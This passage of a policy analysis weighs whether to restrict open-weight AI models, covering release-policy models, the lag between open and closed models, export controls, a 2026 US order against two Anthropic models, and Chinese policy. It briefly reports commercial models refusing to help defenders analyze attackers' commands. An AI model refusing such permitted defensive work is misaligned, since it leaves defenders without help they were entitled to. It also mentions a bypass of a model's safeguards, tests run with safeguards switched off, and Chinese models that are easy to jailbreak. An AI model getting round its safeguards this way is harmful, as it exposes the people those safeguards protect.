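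Inspection systems take even longer to build. Enforcing limits on nuclear weapons took treaties, a permanent inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recounts. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate after more than 50 years. Eight more months would make little difference in either case.

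### Commey's four release policies

Holding back an AI model can also delay defenders. Commey models this with three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders spread across many organizations. Commey scores each of four release policies as its benefits minus its harms. The last column shows how often each policy scored highest across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

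| Policy | Who gets the model | Score with baseline assumptions | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users of a service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, later everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with removable safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

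Restriction gives more access to whichever side finds substitutes faster. If a group finds them at a rate of λ a year and the yearly discount rate is ρ, its discounted time with a comparable model is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After a year of restriction, 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have found a substitute. Releasing the model immediately would therefore also give access to the remaining 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders.

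The result reverses if the adversary is slower. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, immediate release would help another 82 percent of adversaries but only 22 percent of defenders. The adversary rate matches the earlier example of a covert Iranian program, which restriction would hold back more than it would well-connected defenders.

Even when defenders have access to a closed model, it can refuse to do the work they need. After its break-in, Hugging Face turned to an open model partly because commercial models had refused to analyze the attackers' commands. Commey notes that one incident can't show how often this happens.

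Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, as China may have through its own laboratories. Restricting another model doesn't change what that state can do. Release with safeguards is then better if the benefits to defenders and other users outweigh the added misuse by less capable attackers plus any lasting losses from an irreversible release. But Commey's analysis treats states as one group, and a release that gives China nothing new could still help North Korea.

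Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions. Controlled access does well when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Safeguarded release does better when broad access makes defenders much more productive. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year limit Commey set, so he doesn't recommend that length.

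The percentages in the table depend on the range of assumptions Commey tried, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when the range was narrow and 32.3 percent when it was wide. Commey calls the inputs illustrative, and nobody has measured the most important ones.

Commey's model assumes that an adversary can do more harm as soon as it gets the AI. This is reasonable for cyberattacks but fits state weapons programs badly, because a new program may need a decade to produce anything. Commey also discounts the future at 35 percent a year throughout, so harm ten years away counts for only about 3 percent of the same harm today.

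### The chance of being ready in time

Commey has a formula for the chance that selected defenders deploy a defense before an adversary finds a substitute and before the model becomes public:

Chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying, λ is the adversary's rate of finding substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversary if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

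For an eight-month window, τ is two-thirds of a year. Suppose λ is 1, so the adversary takes a year on average. A defense that takes two years on average has a μ of 0.5, and its chance of being ready is 0.333 × 0.632, or about 21 percent. For a defense that takes about five months on average, μ is 2.5 and the chance is 0.714 × 0.903, or about 65 percent.

| Average time to deploy | 4-month window | 8-month window | 12-month window |
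|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| About five months | 49% | 65% | 69% |
| Two years | 13% | 21% | 26% |
| Ten years | 3% | 5% | 6% |

A longer window helps most with defenses that take months, because a two-week patch is usually ready anyway and a ten-year project almost never is. Working faster can help more than a longer window. If defenders halved the average time for the two-year defense, its chance of being ready in time with an eight-month window would rise from 21 to 37 percent. At the original pace, an endless window would raise that chance only to 33 percent, because the adversary would probably find a substitute first.

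The formula overstates the chances of slow projects with fixed stages. It gives a two-year defense some chance of being ready in a few months, which is unrealistic for a vaccine that has to go through several trials. If the defense always took exactly two years, its chance of being ready within eight months would be zero. Fixing the duration changes the five-month result less. A defense that always took exactly 4.8 months would have a 67 percent chance of being ready in time, close to the formula's 65 percent.

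For a state weapons program, the formula sets the deadline too early. Defenders have until the state finishes its weapon, which may be years after it gets the model. In the earlier example, an eight-month lag delayed a 9.6-year program by 5.8 months. For a defense that takes ten years on average, that lag would raise the chance of being ready before the weapon from 62 to 64 percent.

The extra time to prepare is therefore a stronger reason to delay cyber abilities than to delay help to a new state program. Defenders already have years to prepare for such a program if they start early. They have less time when a program is close to completion, but the lag usually adds less time in that case too.

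### What tests of closed models can predict

Without deploying anything, defenders can also use tests of closed models to anticipate what open ones will be able to do next. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step network attack. The open model Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts in July, so defenders who followed the April result had about three months' notice.

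Testing Kimi K3 itself gave defenders far less warning. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, four days before Moonshot published the weights. A direct test shows more precisely what a particular open model can do, but the results may come too late for anyone to act on them.

In the latest warning, from December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no route that the testers deliberately left open. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did. If the lag stays the same, the estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* would put a comparable open model around the middle of 2027.

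Governments could use the same method to forecast when open models will be able to help with weapons work. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons. If open models trail by four to eight months in this work too, a state could begin getting similar help in private sometime between October 2026 and February 2027. Intelligence agencies could use such a forecast to decide which programs to watch more closely, and health agencies to decide which defenses to start first. But nobody has measured the lag for weapons work, so the dates could be wrong by many months.

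## What it takes and costs to keep open models behind

No single government can keep open models far behind closed ones, because a weapons program can download the best open model from any country that publishes one. In December 2026 the best open model was Chinese, so an American ban on open releases would not have changed the lag. China could have lengthened the lag by up to three months, but in November it was still letting Moonshot publish new weights.

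### Measures that slow open models

A government can ban or license the release of models above some level of ability. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a model's assessed risk determines how openly its developer may release it. Any of these rules would bind only developers in that government's jurisdiction. An American rule might also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

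Chip controls act earlier, when a developer trains its model. A developer without enough advanced chips makes weaker models whether or not it publishes them, so these controls can slow a state's own laboratories too. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. A foreign developer could also get around the controls if it can rent the same chips from a cloud company, so governments would have to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

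Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, that chip controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. Delay is enough to preserve the lag. If controls delay every generation of Chinese models by two months, the lag is two months longer for as long as the controls hold.

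Chips are probably easier to control than weights, because few factories can make an advanced chip and anyone can copy a file. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that export controls on software and data have worked far worse than controls on physical goods. The lawyer Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

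Better defenses against distillation would take away whatever time open developers save by copying closed models. If copying saves a developer two months, stopping it completely would add about two months to the lag, but nobody has measured how much time copying actually saves. American laboratories want Congress to shield them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against copying and theft, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026).

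Developers can also voluntarily delay releasing their weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. This needs no law, but it fails if even one capable developer releases its weights. If five developers can match a closed model, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only about 33 percent.

### American rules on weights

American policy has mostly favored publication. In 2024 *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, warned that rival states could use open models in military and intelligence work and learn from their design. It noted that leading laboratories had already built models on the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and that this could undercut the aim of chip controls. The agency still advised the government to monitor open models and not to restrict them yet.

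In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. Besides limiting chip exports, the rule required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The license requirement applied to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations and exempted any model whose weights were public.

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because requiring a license for them would not keep foreigners from getting abilities they could download for free. The controls on weights covered only abilities that open models did not yet have, so a strong open release would have narrowed them automatically. The controls made it harder to move a closed model abroad but did not slow open developers.

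The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models, partly because they might become global standards, and let developers decide whether to publish them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that governments promoting open AI have left its risks "largely unaddressed". According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

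### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most drastic American restriction so far was on closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

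Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order. One legal question was whether letting a foreigner use a model on a company's own servers counts as exporting it.

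The concern turned out to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it, according to a later Anthropic statement reported by MLex (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised the problem.

The Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back gradually. Mythos 5 was at first restored only to American organizations, while Anthropic worked with the government to extend access to other members of Project Glasswing, including foreign ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

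*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. It also mentions a simpler explanation, that Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Since the order was about a flaw in the safeguards, fixing that flaw may have been enough to end the order.

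The order did not hold back open models, and for 18 days it narrowed the gap between them and the best closed model the public could use. Hospitals and software companies using Fable 5 lost access overnight, while a covert weapons program that avoids foreign services would have lost nothing. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that restricting one provider may control a capability, or may only determine who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

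### What one country can do alone

Raschka's figures for December 3, 2026, allow an estimate of what a national ban would achieve. The table shows what the lag would have been if one country's models had never been released.

| Open models removed | Best open model left | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| American | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Chinese | Amazon Ergo (United States), or a better one from a third country | 177 days at most |
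| American and Chinese | The best model from a third country | No estimate |

An American ban would have removed Amazon's Ergo and every other American open model, but it would not have lengthened the lag. A Chinese ban would have lengthened it by up to 84 days. That figure is a maximum because Raschka compares only the Chinese and American leaders, and a developer in a third country may have a better model than Ergo.

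Even a Chinese ban would take time to work. If China had stopped all new releases on December 3, states could have kept using Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag would have grown by a day every day. If American open models stayed 177 days behind, Ergo's successors would match Kimi's score in late February 2027, and the lag would not reach 177 days until then.

A complete end to Chinese releases would add 84 days to the lag but only about two months to a weapons program, and it wouldn't delay China's own programs. In the earlier worked example, a 93-day lag delays the weapon by 2.1 months and a 177-day lag delays it by 4.1 months. This assumes that the AI-assisted work comes first and holds up everything else.

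Other effects could change these results a little. Chinese developers can learn from American open models, as the NTIA warned, so an American ban might slow Chinese releases as well. Ergo or another American model might also be stronger than Kimi in some dangerous subject despite scoring lower overall. The index measures general ability, so its scores don't rule this out.

The same figures suggest that the United States can publish better models without shortening the lag. An American open model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would add nothing to what states can already download, unless it were especially good at weapons-related work. Testers would have to check for that before release.

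A limit covering both the United States and China could lengthen the lag more than a limit in one country, but the two rivals would have to agree on it. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Neither measure restricts open models, but the two governments would need a forum like this to negotiate a limit. They would then have to persuade other countries with capable developers to join, because otherwise the lag would depend on the best open models from those countries.

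### Signs that China may close its models

Beijing has encouraged open models while considering restrictions on them. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security in Washington notes that the options went as far as barring public release (CNAS 2026).

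Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), the article that CNAS was summarizing, argues that openness has suited both the government and the industry so far, but that Beijing may now need to limit it.

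On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply to models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, but not to access through websites, apps and other online services. They would therefore restrict a covert weapons program's ability to get a model on its own computers, which is what it most needs.

The draft may still do little to stop open releases. It simplifies licensing for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public. A new model's weights are not public until the developer releases them, so the effect depends on how officials treat that first release. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, describes outright bans on a narrower group, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national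 data and AI agents that serve national defense.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, took the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open models. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the public consultation on the draft was still open. One release can't show what the final rules will do, but the proposal had not stopped the developer that matters most for the lag from releasing open weights.

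Chinese companies might also close their models without an order from Beijing. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, doubted that the companies' ways of making money from open models would last, and saw no guarantee that government support would continue. A company that stops releasing its models openly can still sell access to them.

If Beijing required licenses, it could choose who received the weights. Programs in Iran or North Korea might have to wait for an American or European open model, but a friendly government might get a Chinese one privately. The public lag would grow while the lag for that government stayed the same.

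### Who bears the costs

Restrictions cost businesses money because open models are cheaper. The Manhattan Institute explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, and that competition pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. In September, Mozilla listed an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. A firm spending $1 million a year on Fable 5 could save about $700,000 a year by switching, if the open model did the work equally well. Waiting another 84 days for a model that good would cost the firm about $160,000.

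Many firms would lose much less. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A firm that can do its work with last year's open model doesn't need to wait for a new one. Delaying only the most capable models by a few months would therefore cost businesses far less than stopping open releases altogether.

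A permanent restriction could do more harm than the sum of these delays. If open models always arrived late, fewer developers might think them worth making, and developers of closed models would face less pressure to keep prices low. Uncertainty about when open models will be released has a similar effect. The Manhattan Institute thinks one reason developers choose Chinese models is that American companies release open ones irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next one.

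Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside or to test whether its safeguards survive retraining. With a longer lag, independent researchers would have to do this on older models, and their results might not hold for new ones. Developers could let some researchers examine a closed model, but the developers would choose which ones.

Allied governments would lose some independence. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government AI projects outside the United States and China, in which 23 of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method build at least partly on an existing open model. A government that does this can keep running its model whatever the US government decides. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no such protection in June.

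Some of the uses that Mozilla describes would still be possible under a restriction on powerful models. In East Africa, for example, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, which only a badly written rule would prevent.

Defenders would lose tools they can adapt and run in private, like those Hugging Face used after its break-in. Limits on closed models can also hurt defenders. Mythos 5 was meant partly for organizations repairing software, and the June order took it away from all of them at once. The foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longest to get it back.

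The United States might also lose influence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's open models to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. Sharma describes China as giving the weights away, selling products around them and benefiting when customers come to depend on those products. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also from CSIS, thinks the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

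The comparison with Huawei is limited because replacing a telephone network takes years, while a company can often switch AI models in days or keep running an old one. A company would depend more on China if it also bought Chinese cloud services, and the United States has little to gain from pushing it toward them.

American critics of restriction mostly share this concern. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalizing open models would cede leadership in them to other countries. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet as well as critical work by the US military. Microsoft earns money by hosting open models, so it isn't neutral. Ordinary software is also easier to inspect and repair than a model's weights, so open-source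 software's good record is only partly reassuring about open models.

Chinese models could also be less safe for the people who adopt them. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American models. This is a risk for companies that let a model handle their customers' data, though it matters little to a weapons program.

The institute proposes giving laboratories the antitrust protection they want if they promise to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have tested the risks. On Raschka's figures, such releases could catch up with the Chinese models without shortening the lag. But if China later closed its models, the American schedule would determine the lag, and Washington would have a reason to slow that schedule.

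### Terrorists, novices and the case for restriction

Restriction makes more sense against small groups than against most states, because small groups have fewer other routes to a comparable model. A terrorist cell can't train a frontier model and is unlikely to steal one. With a lag of eight months, the earlier formula gives an average wait of 7.9 months for a cell whose other routes succeed at a rate of 0.05 a year, and 4.4 months for a state whose routes succeed at a rate of 2 a year.

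Delay also helps sooner against such groups, because they don't need ten years to build an arsenal. If a new AI ability doubled the yearly chance that a small group kills a million people, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, keeping that ability out of open models for another 84 days would save about 230 lives on average. That number is hypothetical, but unlike the estimate for a state, it doesn't depend on where AI fits into a long program.

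Safeguards and monitoring are also more useful against novices, who may give away a dangerous plan to the company behind a closed model. Open models remove that protection. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to develop more open models but accepts that users can often easily remove their safeguards.

Trials with novices only partly support this argument, because AI helped them much less in the laboratory than at the computer. Open models have since caught up with the models used in those trials. If the models already available are enough to help a terrorist, it is too late to hold back new ones. Otherwise, the next few generations are the ones to worry about, and developers can still decide whether to publish them.

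This is a good reason for caution with the most capable open models, even if the lag does nothing to slow state programs. But an American ban has the same weakness against terrorists as against states, because both can download Chinese models. It would work only for abilities that American open models have and Chinese ones lack.

Limits on publishing weights also miss part of the danger from states. In its position on open models, Anthropic worries most about authoritarian governments having powerful AI of their own, whether or not the weights are public. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese military alone. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but it is right that a ban on publication can't stop such a model. Chip controls might at least slow its training.

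A narrower option is to let developers publish a model but keep the most dangerous knowledge out of it, for example by removing certain biology papers from the training data. Businesses, allies and most researchers could then use a nearly current model, while open models fell further behind in weapons-related abilities. A well-funded state could try to restore the knowledge by training the model further on its own data, which would be harder for a small group. The approach depends on Chinese developers doing the same, since users who wanted the missing knowledge could otherwise download a Chinese model.
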